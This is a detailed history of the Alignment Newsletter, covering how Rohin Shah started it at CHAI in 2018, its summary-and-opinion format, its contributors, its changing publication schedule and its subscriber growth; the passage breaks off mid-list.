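# The Alignment Newsletter, April 2018 to late 2019

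## How the newsletter began

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 as an email digest of new research on AI alignment. Each issue listed recent papers and blog posts, many with a short summary and Shah's opinion. About eighty issues had gone out by the end of 2019. A few other people began contributing in autumn 2018, but Shah wrote most of the content, according to the encyclopedia-style entry *Alignment Newsletter* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

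AI alignment is the work of making AI systems try to do what people want them to do. *The Problem of AI Alignment*, a set of slides by Shah, explains why this is difficult. Most AI methods start from a specification and look for a way to meet it. A search algorithm receives a goal state and finds a path to it. A reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and finds the behaviour with the highest expected score. In both cases somebody has to write the specification and can get it wrong. Shah argued that the right specification becomes much harder to provide as tasks grow more complex. Winning at chess is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable rule for being a good household assistant. A machine that did extremely well by a slightly mistaken rule might do things its owner never wanted.

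### A small field with a scattered literature

Few people worked on this problem full time in 2018. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah guessed that if most technical safety researchers and most AI strategy and policy researchers had subscribed, they would number only 100 or 200.

Even a field of that size was not easy to follow, because its members published in many different places. Academics posted papers to arXiv, a preprint server, among many machine learning papers on other subjects. Laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind presented results on their own blogs. Other researchers wrote on personal blogs or on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and much of this writing never became a paper. The Alignment Forum, a site linked to LessWrong and specifically for alignment research, opened only during the newsletter's first year.

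Some digests already existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does mathematical work on alignment, sent out a newsletter, and its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) came out about two weeks before Shah's first issue. It presented news of the field as a list of links, including a new OpenAI paper on interpretable machine learning and two blog posts by the researcher Paul Christiano, one of them on arguments about "fast takeoff" (a very rapid jump in what AI systems can do). Readers could learn from a link and a title that a piece existed, but not much about whether it was worth reading. MIRI also passed on Christiano's offer of $120,000 in total to independent researchers with promising alignment projects. If outsiders could win money for such work, the next result worth reading might well come from someone with no laboratory page or publication list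 to check.

Shah had to piece together an understanding of the field from the same materials. He found items for the newsletter through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sorting through new arXiv papers. Arxiv Sanity was his main source for academic work.

### From a seminar to a public email

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a student, is a research group at UC Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It was still young in 2018: Andrew Critch, who had helped launch it while on leave from MIRI, agreed to become its first research scientist that spring, as MIRI reported in the same March issue. Shah was also new to CHAI. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he had begun his PhD in program synthesis, the study of how computers can write programs automatically, and moved to CHAI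 at the start of his fourth year after he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. In a comment under the retrospective, he later described himself as "still new to the field" when the newsletter began.

Shah recalled that a participant at one of CHAI's seminars suggested that members take turns finding new research papers and sending them to the others. He already had a system for finding new papers for himself, so he volunteered to do it alone. He reasoned that he could save his colleagues more time by adding a quick summary of each paper and saying under what circumstances someone should read it. This was less extra work for him than it would have been for most people, because he was already summarizing papers for his own notes. He estimated that the newsletter initially took four to five hours a week beyond the reading he would have done anyway.

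Shah sent five emails inside CHAI over a little under two months, so the internal version started around mid-February 2018. He called them weekly when he announced the public version, but five in about eight weeks is closer to one every eleven days. By the fourth email he had realized that he could not summarize every link he found, so he began sending some without summaries. Two items from the fifth, a paper on defending image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures and a DeepMind blog post about programs that generate images, have no summary in his records. He also sorted the items into more categories, because readers seemed to need them.

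By Shah's account, his colleagues at CHAI found the emails useful fairly quickly, and he began to think about a public version that could save more people time. He held off because it still seemed to him "nascent and in flux". In the meantime he moved his notes into a database and wrote a script to turn its entries into an email. The script's repository, HumanCompatibleAI's *recon-email* (2018), dates from 30 March 2018, ten days before the first public issue. Its description includes the phrase "reconnaissance email", and Shah numbered the internal issues under the label "Recon", so this was evidently the newsletter's working name before it went public.

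On 9 April 2018 Shah sent the first issue to two addresses, his own and a test recipient's. He then announced the newsletter on LessWrong, explaining that he had been writing emails for CHAI about the latest work relevant to alignment and that they had proved useful enough to make public. When people took an interest, he added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive so that new readers could catch up on roughly two months of earlier research. The second issue went out a week after the first to 141 subscribers, nearly all of whom Shah attributed to the announcement.

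Almost everything known about these months comes from Shah, who wrote most of it down a year later. The few other records are consistent with his account. CHAI's September 2019 notice, *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), describes the newsletter as "incubated at CHAI during 2018". The date of the code repository also fits, and Shah's index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), dates the first issue 9 April and the next ones at seven-day intervals. Shah's account is the only source for his reasons.

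*The Alignment Newsletter #3* (2018), an early public issue dated 23 April, already had the basic format that readers came to know. It opens with highlights, starting with "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a co-author. Shah's entry begins with the paper's central analogy. When one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act for them, the principal wants the agent's incentives to match their own. In theory, a contract that covered every contingency would achieve this, but real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee them all. The designer of an AI system who tries to write a full specification faces much the same problem. The paper draws on law and economics, where a machine learning researcher would not ordinarily look for alignment work.

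### Why Shah waited

Shah thought that everyone who starts a project draws on a community's limited supply of "people's willingness to try out new things", and that a project which fails leaves less for the next person. He argued in the retrospective that if two to five alignment newsletters had already started and failed, his own would have had a much harder time, because people would have expected it to fail too and would not have subscribed.

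Two policies followed. The first was to finish most of the experimenting before asking strangers for their attention, and Shah used the weeks inside CHAI to do this. His readers then were colleagues, one of whom had originally proposed circulating papers, so he could try bare links and extra categories that might have put off new subscribers. He compared this with the standard advice to startups, which is to iterate quickly and test whether anyone wants the product. He was not sure how far he had departed from that advice, since a trial within CHAI might count as such a test. But he thought he had planned more beforehand than a startup would, because a startup faces fierce competition and has no reason to care whether it uses up a common resource. I think the size of the field strengthens his case only for the core audience.

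Perhaps 200 people worked in the area, so a weak first issue would have reached most of the readers Shah especially wanted, and he would have had no other group of specialists to try a better one on.

The other policy was a private commitment to keep writing for at least six months, until early October 2018, as long as most other people still found the newsletter valuable. Shah would stop if everyone agreed that it was useless or harmful, but not just because he had lost faith in it himself. He wanted any failure to be informative. If nobody wanted to read a newsletter about AI alignment, the attempt would at least show that, but if he simply lost motivation, he would have used up other people's goodwill and taught them nothing.

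Shah said he could not point to any good outcome of the six-month policy, though he still thought it was right. This is only weak evidence against the policy, since such a promise matters only if the person who made it wants to quit. But because the promise was private, it cannot have persuaded anyone to subscribe. The argument about shared willingness is plausible but untested, because there was no series of failed alignment newsletters to compare this one with. Shah also warned that he was surely rationalizing some of his early decisions with hindsight.

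Shah's one clear regret was that he had not studied other newsletters in more detail before starting. He named Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research and policy by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, which is heavy on opinion. Shah thought it plausible that a closer look would have shown him the value of opinions and fuller summaries from the beginning, instead of a couple of months later. The first public issue did contain opinions, so the later change was one of degree. For instance, he wrote that he did not know the literature behind a report on a competition to attack and defend image classifiers well, and had found the report very useful as an overview. He listed hardly any other mistakes, which he attributed mainly to how little feedback he received.

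Brief notes suited Shah's original aim, which was to give technical safety researchers a list of each week's relevant readings and help them decide which to read. He knew that newcomers without a mentor might also learn from the newsletter, but did not expect that benefit to be large. A year later, his main aim was still to help technical researchers, but he now often tried to tell them enough that they did not have to read the original paper or post.

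## How an issue was put together

Every item in the newsletter began as a link Shah had come across, and by April 2019 two of his sources had stopped working well. He wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that Twitter had started showing him controversial posts instead of academic ones, even though he tried not to click on the controversial ones, and that Arxiv Sanity was "basically not working any more" for reasons he could not work out. He asked readers for alternatives and warned that he might fall back on academic papers that interested him, whether or not they were new.

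In a comment under the EA Forum copy of the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah estimated that he could decide fairly accurately in about five minutes whether a piece belonged in the newsletter. Reading and summarizing it took longer. Shah's *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* mentions that in August 2019 he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably want to send out. He covered only public documents, not drafts that researchers shared privately.

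### The spreadsheet and its changelog

A chosen item went into the public spreadsheet under a category such as "Interpretability" (research on understanding what a trained system is doing). Some items also got a summary and a separately labelled opinion. Many appeared with only a title, the authors' names and a link.

Shah told readers to stop thinking of him as the person who summarizes papers every week. He wrote that he maintained "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and incidentally sent out its changelog, a list of what had changed since the last version. Someone who read only the changelog would miss most of the spreadsheet's uses. A researcher starting a literature review could go to the relevant category and use the summaries to decide what to read in full. Someone who came across a new paper could first search for its title and read the summary, which Shah expected to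 be more useful than the abstract in most cases. He also suggested searching for a concept to find other writing about it, especially for ideas from outside academia, which Google Scholar handles badly.

Shah used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper. He admitted that it was probably more useful to him than to anyone else, since he had invented the categories and knew what was in them. The spreadsheet held nothing from before 2018, and he often left out good work in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an ideal reasoning agent is, because he found it hard to understand.

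The script that turned the spreadsheet into an email stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if the "Summarizer" column held anything other than "Richard" (Richard Ngo), "Dan H" (Dan Hendrycks) or a blank, which meant Shah. Ngo and Hendrycks were the first two people to join Shah, who had added the column and changed a few lines of code to match when Ngo began contributing. Shah later added a tag that found an earlier entry and linked to it, after months of copying such links by hand.

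Such checks catch missing text but not misplaced text. In one issue from late 2019, a reader noticed that Shah's opinion of a progress update from the research group Ought had been printed under an unrelated paper, in place of another summarizer's opinion.

The script produced a public issue for subscribers and an internal version for CHAI that kept any strong criticism Shah had written. Shah said it took about half an hour to assemble the entries for the public issue, send the draft out for proofreading, correct the typos and update the database. He did this himself until September 2019, when CHAI announced that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

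### AN #13

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), dated 2 July, is a typical early issue, and LessWrong's moderators later featured it as a good place to start. (Issues are usually cited in the form AN #13.) It lists 25 items and opens with two highlights, which Shah thought most worth a researcher's time. After the highlights, the longest section, "Technical AI alignment", has subsections on topics such as research agendas, agent foundations, learning what humans want and preventing bad behaviour. The remaining sections cover near-term concerns, AI capabilities and news, in that order. Each highlight appears again under its category, with a note that the summary is above, so that a reader interested in only one topic can still find it.

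Sixteen of the 25 items are bare links, and seven have both a summary and an opinion. Shah wrote a two-sentence summary, without an opinion, for an item on the results of an OpenAI contest. The remaining item is a long FAQ about Paul Christiano's research agenda, which he recommended but declined to summarize. Both items under "Agent foundations" are bare links, which fits what he later said about his difficulties with that subject.

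The first highlight is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that OpenAI had trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight. The system had started to beat amateurs in a restricted version of the game, and OpenAI hoped to beat top professionals that August. Shah's summary is a list of points. OpenAI trained the networks with a scaled-up version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks learned by playing against themselves, without records of human games, although people had designed intermediate rewards and some rules of thumb for exploration. Training used 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. One online commenter estimated the cost at $2,500 an hour, and Shah inferred that the total was probably in the millions of dollars.

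Shah also checked OpenAI's headline figures against each other to work out the game's speed, which they didn't give directly. The system played 900 years of Dota, or about 330,000 days, every day across 128,000 processors, so each one ran the game at about 2.6 times real time. Shah thought the true speed was probably much higher, with a good part of it wasted on interruptions and communication between machines.

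Two of the points listed in the summary are really judgements. Shah wrote that he was "particularly surprised" that long-term strategic planning had needed no fundamentally new technique. He also reported that a version of the code with a serious bug had still learned to beat humans, and added, "Not encouraging for safety." Later in the same issue he used the bug for nearly the opposite purpose. A LessWrong user, zhukeepa, had argued in an essay that an AI system which modifies itself needs something like a proof that each change is good. Shah answered that a bad change would probably just make the system perform worse, as the bug in OpenAI Five had, and that a competent system could notice and undo it. The two remarks are compatible, since a bug can be both hard to notice and fairly harmless, but he did not connect them.

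In the labelled opinion, Shah compared two ways of making progress. He might have been more excited by a system that learned from human games and then improved through practice, because that approach could carry over to tasks with plenty of human data but no simulator. But such a system would also be tied to Dota to some extent, and he doubted that relying on human data would lead to general intelligence. OpenAI's result suggested that existing methods could solve any task with a simulator, a way to explore and frequent rewards. He wrote that this "really is pushing the boundary on generality".

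The comments under the LessWrong copy corrected the entry in two places. The summary says that the five networks all observed the "full" state of the game. When a reader called Raemon asked whether this meant the whole map, Shah explained that he meant everything visible to any of the five teammates. The email had also presented long-term planning as something OpenAI had already achieved. Raemon asked why experts had expected this to be so hard, and Shah offered several guesses but concluded, "I don't know." Perhaps Dota has few enough realistic strategies that a system with this much computing power can learn each one separately. Or perhaps OpenAI Five was winning through precise control of its characters and was still worse than people at long-term planning, in which case the experts had been right.

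### An opinion that ends in confusion

Shah's entry on "Optimization Amplifies", a post by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, is shorter and more abstract. Garrabrant asks why AI alignment needs mathematicians. Scientists are good at telling apart probabilities of 0.01%, 50% and 99.99%, while mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. Being 99.99% confident that an AI system was aligned would be a huge success, and the last 0.01% of doubt would hardly seem worth the effort of removing.

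Garrabrant answers that strong optimization changes extreme probabilities. Shah gives the example of drawing numbers from a normal distribution. A draw lands at least four standard deviations above the mean about three times in 100,000. A million draws produce about 32 such numbers on average, so the largest of the million is almost certain to be one. Similarly, a system that searches a vast number of plans for the highest-scoring one may well choose a plan so unusual that nobody would have come across it by chance, which makes even a flaw that affects one plan in a million a realistic concern.

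Shah's opinion began, "I think I agree with this post?" He accepted the argument in the case of a superintelligence vastly smarter than humans. But he wrote that people optimize against each other all the time and keep each other in check fairly well without a deep understanding of how humans work. He thought they could perhaps preserve that situation step by step as AI systems became more powerful. He ended by saying he was "pretty confused on this point".

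Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied in the comments. He read the post as a more explicit statement of an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogues on "security mindset", the habit of designing software on the assumption that someone will attack it. On this view, software that must withstand human attackers needs the same kind of approach as software that must withstand a superintelligence, but failure usually does much less damage when the attackers are human. Shah agreed. He said he had probably been doubtful because he did not expect the AI systems people deploy to look like a single agent pursuing fixed preferences, though he could not yet explain why he expected this.

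The opinion in the email is about whether humans can restrain each other, but the doubt behind it is about what kind of machine people will build. A single comment brought out that doubt, which is a good argument for publishing half-formed opinions when someone qualified is likely to answer. Subscribers who read only the email saw only the weaker objection.

### From advertisements to explanations

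An issue from late 2019 has ten entries, all with summaries. Four people wrote the summaries, and each entry gives its summarizer's name, so "My opinion" has become "Rohin's opinion" or "Asya's opinion". References to earlier issues, which Shah had spelled out in words in AN #13, are now short bracketed links. Seven entries have an opinion, the same number as in AN #13. The long list of bare links is gone, though another issue from that autumn still has one. Shah had said in April 2019 that he would keep adding every link to the spreadsheet even if not all of them could be summarized, so a paper missing from the email might still be there.

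Shah (2021), in his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, described the change as a move from "advertisements" to "explanations". An advertisement states the problem and the results without really explaining how the researchers got them. It is meant to help someone decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the key insights behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that a reader can learn them without opening the paper. The contest entry in AN #13 is an advertisement. It says that the winners modified existing algorithms, such as joint PPO and Rainbow, and used no parts specific to the video game, but not how they changed the algorithms.

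The first highlight of the late 2019 issue, by a summarizer named Nicholas, explains MuZero, a DeepMind program that matched the best existing system at Go, chess and shogi and set a new standard on Atari video games without being told the rules. Nicholas describes its three parts. One turns past observations into an internal state, another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward will follow, and the third suggests which moves to consider and estimates how good the position is. Together they let MuZero try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Nicholas and Shah then each give an opinion. Nicholas worries that MuZero's plans are hard to audit, because they are made of internal states that need not mean anything to a human. In an opinion he marks as more speculative than usual, Shah explains why it helps to predict only what matters for playing well.

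Explanations were not new in 2019, as the entry on Garrabrant's post shows, and comparing two issues cannot date the drift precisely. Shah's accounts of it also differ. In 2019 he said that he did not know why his summaries had grown. Two years later he could at least explain why there were fewer of them. He had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of the field. He conceded that this made the newsletter a worse overview. A reader learns very little from a bare link, but can see from sixteen of them what other people are working on, including people whose work Shah would not have chosen to explain.

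The layout changed much less. In April 2019 Shah called the newsletter "a giant wall of text" and asked for a volunteer to improve it, as long as this took no more than about half an hour of his time a week. The redesign did not come until March 2020.

### Why there were opinions, and why they were mild

Shah thought opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that many papers and posts aim more at looking impressive than at conveying facts. Even honest ones are biased, because the people who write up an idea are those who already believe it matters. A researcher who did not do the work can put it in context, which helps most when the reader does not know the subject well enough to discount the authors' enthusiasm. Shah recognized that this was a problem for his own posts, which he also summarized, and he had no easy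 solution.

From the beginning, though, he avoided strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He gave three reasons for this rule:

- His criticisms were often too harsh or rested on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or a research agenda, he put the chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion at about 90%.
- The newsletter probably influenced a large share of the people thinking about AI safety, so he wanted to give space to views he disagreed with and not attack a caricature of them. (The danger he had in mind was an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because everyone sees that others hold it, although overall he was "not too worried" about it.)
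- He did not want to alienate people, even when his criticism was accurate.

The 90% figure is Shah's guess about himself, not a count, although he said much the same in 2021. It is also hard to reconcile with his argument for giving opinions. He expected authors to have good reasons for their approach that they don't write down, and a conversation would bring those out. But if authors also overrate their own work, as he believed, talking to them would tend to raise his opinion whether or not the work deserved it. The estimate supports caution in print, but it does not show that his less favorable first impression was usually wrong.

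The rule did not stop Shah from disagreeing. AN #13 includes Abram Demski's post "Policy Approval", which argues that an AI system could optimize the true human utility function (a complete score of how good each outcome is for people) and still not be aligned. "I disagree with the post but most likely I don't understand it," Shah wrote, and he called his own reading of the argument a strawman. The same issue covers Vadim Kosoy's agenda, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligence. Shah said that this would take longer than the time available, and that such a basic disagreement made it hard for him to judge the agenda itself. Readers could tell from both entries where he stood, but not how strongly he felt or what he would have said to a colleague.

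He conceded that not saying everything he believed made him more likely to say something false by accident or leave a wrong impression. He also conceded that disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, since it shows where people are confused and lets them combine what they know, but he said it did not have to happen in the newsletter. He expressed stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum, in emails, in person and in the version for CHAI.

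Shah's answer is reasonable for active researchers. He could raise doubts about their work with them directly, where they could reply, and a two-paragraph opinion in a mass email is a poor place for a technical argument. The answer works less well for everyone else. Of the channels he named, only the Alignment Forum was public. His opinions were supposed to be most helpful to people not close to the work, and those people were the least likely to follow an argument there or to know him personally.

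Shah's rule of holding back the harshest criticism risked leaving readers with a wrong impression, which he called "a real cost". A subscriber who read a mild opinion couldn't tell whether Shah had mild doubts or had saved severe ones for CHAI. He explained the rule publicly only a year after the first issue, in an appendix that he said he did not much care whether people read. A line in each issue saying that the summarizers held back their harshest criticism would have been easy to add and would have removed much of the problem.

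The rule may also have been one reason Shah got little feedback. One commenter on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* thought the rule was sensible for a newsletter, but said that without strong negative opinions they seldom felt an urgent need to correct something.

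## Who wrote it and how often it appeared

In the newsletter's first year, each issue took Shah about 15 hours. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he put the year's total at 700 to 800 hours. He would have done much of the reading and summarizing anyway, for his own benefit, so he estimated that the newsletter itself had added 300 to 400 hours. That was about as much time as he had spent on two research projects combined, which he called "state of the world" and "learning biases", including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

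The extra time grew from four or five hours a week for the early issues to eight to ten by April 2019, although the total for each issue had barely changed. At first Shah wanted to read a great many papers anyway, so most of the newsletter's material took him little extra work. A year later he was less inclined to read so much, and more than half of his 15 hours was work he did for other people.

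His summaries had also become longer and more detailed, but his hours did not increase because two other people had begun to write some of them. Richard Ngo volunteered in September 2018 and covered a variety of topics. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and concentrated on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and uncertainty (whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong). Together they spent two to five hours on each issue, which was at most about a quarter of the work.

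More writing was appearing than Shah could cover, especially since the Alignment Forum had opened. He doubted that he could rely on other writers in the long term, because it was hard to coordinate them and keep up the quality. In April 2019 he considered paying a small team, letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions, or writing good guides for new summarizers, but he decided against all three. The main benefit of summarizing everything would have been a more complete spreadsheet, which he did not think was worth the effort. He preferred to summarize a smaller share of what came out, especially as the newsletter was already so long that people probably didn't read all of it.

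### From weekly to fortnightly and back

By April 2019, Shah had replaced his original six-month commitment to the newsletter with a rolling three-month one. If he decided to stop, he would use those three months to work out what should happen to it. He never regarded the weekly schedule as an obligation, however. He had fallen more than a week behind in the month or two before the anniversary, and he did not consider this a mistake. He argued that if he had to treat every delay as a failure, he would need to be much more careful about what he agreed to do, and other important work would suffer.

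Shah's index gives dates in the titles of most of the first sixteen issues, and they fit a strict weekly schedule up to AN #16 on 23 July 2018. Later titles have no dates, but other forum pages date some of those issues. The links listed under the retrospective date AN #53 to 18 April 2019 and AN #145 to 9 April 2021. Similar links under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post about a design for an AI system without large ambitions, date AN #54 and AN #87. LessWrong dates AN #58 in its list of posts on mesa-optimization, the possibility that a trained system will search for ways to reach a goal of its own. AN #62 links to a call for contributors that Shah posted on 21 August 2019, so it presumably came out on or after that day.

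| Issues | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| AN #1 to #53 | 9 April 2018 to 18 April 2019 | 7.2 days |
| AN #53 to #58 | 18 April to 24 June 2019 | 13.4 days |
| AN #58 to #62 | 24 June to 21 August 2019 or later | at least 14.5 days |
| AN #62 to #87 | 21 August 2019 or later to 19 February 2020 | at most 7.3 days |
| AN #87 to #145 | 19 February 2020 to 9 April 2021 | 7.2 days |

The newsletter came out weekly in its first year, apart from a delay Shah admitted to that made AN #53 ten days late. Publication began to slow before the summer. AN #54 came out on 28 April, and the next four issues took eight weeks.

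Shah quickly returned to a nearly weekly schedule, sending 25 issues in at most 26 weeks between AN #62 and AN #87. Counting back from AN #87 at one issue a week puts AN #81 at about 8 January 2020 and AN #84 at about 29 January. The second date roughly fits the title of AN #84, "Reviewing AI alignment work in 2018-19", since somebody posted a review of that period on the forum on 28 January. The newsletter stayed close to weekly for the rest of 2020. AN #93 came out around 1 April 2020, and 52 more issues followed in the 53 weeks to AN #145.

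By April 2021, Shah had forgotten that the newsletter was fortnightly for four months in the summer of 2019, less than two years earlier. Just before the third anniversary, he was puzzled to find that he had only reached AN #145, when three years of weekly issues should have taken him to AN #157. He knew he had skipped a couple of weeks, but twelve seemed too many. He then discovered the fortnightly schedule, which he had mentioned in his call for contributors at the time. "I had no memory of this," he wrote. The dates support his explanation. About nine of the missing issues fall between AN #53 and AN #62, and occasional delays over the other two and a half years account for the rest. His lapse matters because most of what is known about the newsletter depends on his memory.

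### The August 2019 call

The call is better evidence of why the newsletter slowed down than anything Shah wrote later, because he posted it while the newsletter was still fortnightly. He explained that he had been giving the newsletter less time because many other things seemed more important. He had become more optimistic about his other work, and he no longer found reading papers as useful as he had at the start. More research was also coming out, and his backlog of over 100 articles would have filled about ten issues of ten entries each, roughly the number missed during the slow months.

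Shah also had a reason unrelated to time. As he learned more, he had developed what he called "my own idiosyncratic beliefs", and he thought he had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He expected to do worse at an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opposing position well enough to pass as someone who holds it. He could still do it with a lot of effort, but a newsletter that summarizes dozens of other people's arguments requires doing it routinely. He hoped that with more writers the newsletter would reflect a wider range of opinions.

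A commenter on the retrospective had recommended the same remedy that April to protect against information cascades. The commenter argued that if two contributors published different opinions of a paper, readers would be much less likely to adopt either one just because it had appeared in the newsletter. In an issue from that autumn, Hendrycks and Shah each gave an opinion of the same research agenda. Hendrycks called it a welcome update to "Concrete Problems", an earlier list of safety problems, because it was more current and dealt with deep learning as well as reinforcement learning. Shah particularly liked its clearer connection to alignment. They valued different things in the agenda, but both opinions were favourable, so readers saw little of the disagreement that the commenter had in mind.

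Shah described the arrangement as experimental and gave it about an 80% chance of becoming long-term. New summarizers would choose articles that interested them and write both the summaries and the opinions. He wanted people likely to contribute at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month for training. People with deep expertise in a subject the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), only had to be likely to cover the relevant papers for six months. Otherwise he asked for basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety, some knowledge of the topic and good writing, though he encouraged people who doubted their writing to apply anyway.

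Applicants had until 6 September to submit a sample summary and opinion. Shah expected this to take one to four hours and suggested six articles, including one on unaltered photographs that fool image classifiers and one on building general AI by having algorithms design other algorithms. He might publish the sample if the applicant agreed.

In return he offered practice in analytical writing, a reason to read papers and perhaps some feedback on ideas about safety, although he did not know how much. The newsletter had made him well known in some communities, but he could not say whether it would do the same for a contributor. He could not promise money either. He thought he could get a grant if he decided that paying people was worthwhile, but there was some chance that the paperwork and taxes would take up all the time the new writers saved him.

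Shah told applicants that he could not currently publish a normal-length issue every week. His strongest argument for applying was that they would "likely be causally responsible" for a return to weekly issues.

He was also looking for a publisher to spend one to three hours a week assembling issues and doing jobs he had never got to, such as improving the design, publicizing the newsletter and testing which versions readers responded to. So many people were interested that he soon added a note saying he would be "shocked if none of them worked out".

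### Who joined

On 28 September, about three weeks after the deadline, CHAI announced that the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and standard procedures. Georg Arndt was now the publisher. CHAI's notice first describes the contributors as "paid to summarize content", but its list of changes says only that everyone helping had the option of being paid. The notice doesn't give the amount or say how many people accepted payment. In April, Shah had decided against paying a team, but he had since changed his mind.

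The published headcounts do not match exactly, partly because they measure different things at different times:

- In April 2019 Shah counted two additional writers, Ngo and Hendrycks.
- In September 2019 CHAI counted eight active summarizers, without making clear whether this included Shah.
- In April 2021 Shah said he had taken on six contributors after the call, which made nine people besides himself who "could in theory contribute".

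Ngo, Hendrycks and six recruits make eight, one fewer than Shah's later figure. The bylines suggest that the ninth was a summarizer named Cody, who wrote an entry in AN #60. On a fortnightly schedule, that issue would have come out in late July 2019, after the retrospective and before the call. If CHAI's figure left Shah out, one of the nine may have been inactive or yet to start that September. If it included him, two may have been.

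Bylines usually give only a first name and don't show when a person joined. Asya and Nicholas, whose entries appear in late 2019, were probably among the six.

Shah credited the recruits with the return to a weekly schedule, and the timing mostly supports him. But weekly issues resumed in late August, while applications were open until 6 September and the new writers still had to learn the work. Shah must have sped up before most of them could contribute much, perhaps by using sample entries or clearing some of the backlog himself. The extra writers are a more convincing explanation for the pace over the following months. He said in 2021 that they had worked out great, that training them had been easier than he expected, and that he had spent less time on the newsletter as a result.

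### One writer again

By April 2021, more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was again producing most of the content. Most of the recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped or cut back. Shah would have had to recruit new people periodically to keep a team going, and he chose not to, but he was still willing to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries.

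By then he had more help with publishing than with writing. Arndt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, shared the publishing and organization with Sawyer Bernath of the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Shah asked readers to see the end of recruitment as a decision "not to continue the program despite its success", because he had moved towards a shorter list of articles that reflected his own view of the field. He said his views had settled shortly after the first anniversary. Before that, by his account, everything had probably still seemed confusing to him, and his views had changed wildly every couple of months.

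In August 2019 Shah had treated his idiosyncratic beliefs as a weakness that other writers could correct, but by 2021 he was using those beliefs to choose articles. The change made the newsletter much easier for one person to write, and it stayed weekly after most of the team left. But it didn't solve the problem he had described in the call. If he had become worse at seeing a post from its author's point of view, there were fewer other writers to compensate now that he wrote most of the newsletter himself.

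The newsletter did not stay weekly for much longer. The audio version of AN #163, read by Robert Miles, came out on 8 September 2021, 18 issues and about 22 weeks after AN #145. Only nine more issues followed in the next ten months, the last of them AN #172 on 5 July 2022. These two dates come from MyPodcastData's list of the audio episodes, *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, so the emails may be slightly older.

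Shah opened AN #172 with an apology for the "long hiatus". He said he had been very busy for the past few months and also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but did not think he could commit to a weekly issue. AN #172 contained no research summaries, only job advertisements, prizes and similar notices whose deadlines had not yet passed. In 2018 he had promised himself six months of issues so that the newsletter would not end just because he lost motivation, and it lasted more than four years before motivation became a problem.

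AN #173 appeared on the podcast on 21 July 2022. It was a full issue again, with highlights on DeepMind's language models. Shah, who had joined DeepMind by then, wrote every summary. No further issue had appeared by July 2026, when Shah's index, which described the newsletter as "a weekly publication", still ended with AN #173.

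## Who read it and what it did for the field

On 5 April 2019, four days before its first anniversary, the newsletter had 889 subscribers. About 450 of them (just over 50%) opened a typical issue, and 90 to 130 (10–15%) followed a link. Shah understood these rates to be very high for a mailing list, but he suspected that online shops lower the average because they benefit from sending many emails even if few people read them.

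The list grew in bursts. Seven weeks brought in 520 people, nearly three-fifths of the total, and the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* gives Shah's explanation for each:

| Between issues | Subscribers | Gain | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN #1 and #2 | 2 to 141 | 139 | The first announcement |
| AN #3 and #4 | 148 to 238 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| AN #14 and #15 | 328 to 405 | 77 | None (he thought he had known at the time) |
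| AN #16 and #17 | 412 to 524 | 112 | A tweet by Miles Brundage on 23 July 2018 |
| AN #17 and #18 | 524 to 553 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's featuring of AN #13 |
| AN #18 and #19 | 553 to 590 | 37 | After-effects of the previous two weeks |
| AN #30 and #31 | 653 to 689 | 36 | A blog post by Rosie Campbell |

In the other weeks the newsletter gained about eight subscribers on average. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had tweeted a list of his favourite newsletters, which seems to have brought in more people than LessWrong's featuring of AN #13 on its front page. Nobody can separate the effect of the featuring from that of the Slate Star Codex post two days earlier. Shah had done nothing to publicize the newsletter since the announcement, because he doubted that readers who came through publicity would have the background to follow it.

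By April 2021 the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, and about 39% of them opened an issue and 4% clicked a link. The number of people opening it had therefore roughly doubled, while the number clicking had hardly changed.

### Subscribers from outside the field

Shah did not know who most of these people were, since by his estimate the field itself could account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. He sorted them roughly as follows:

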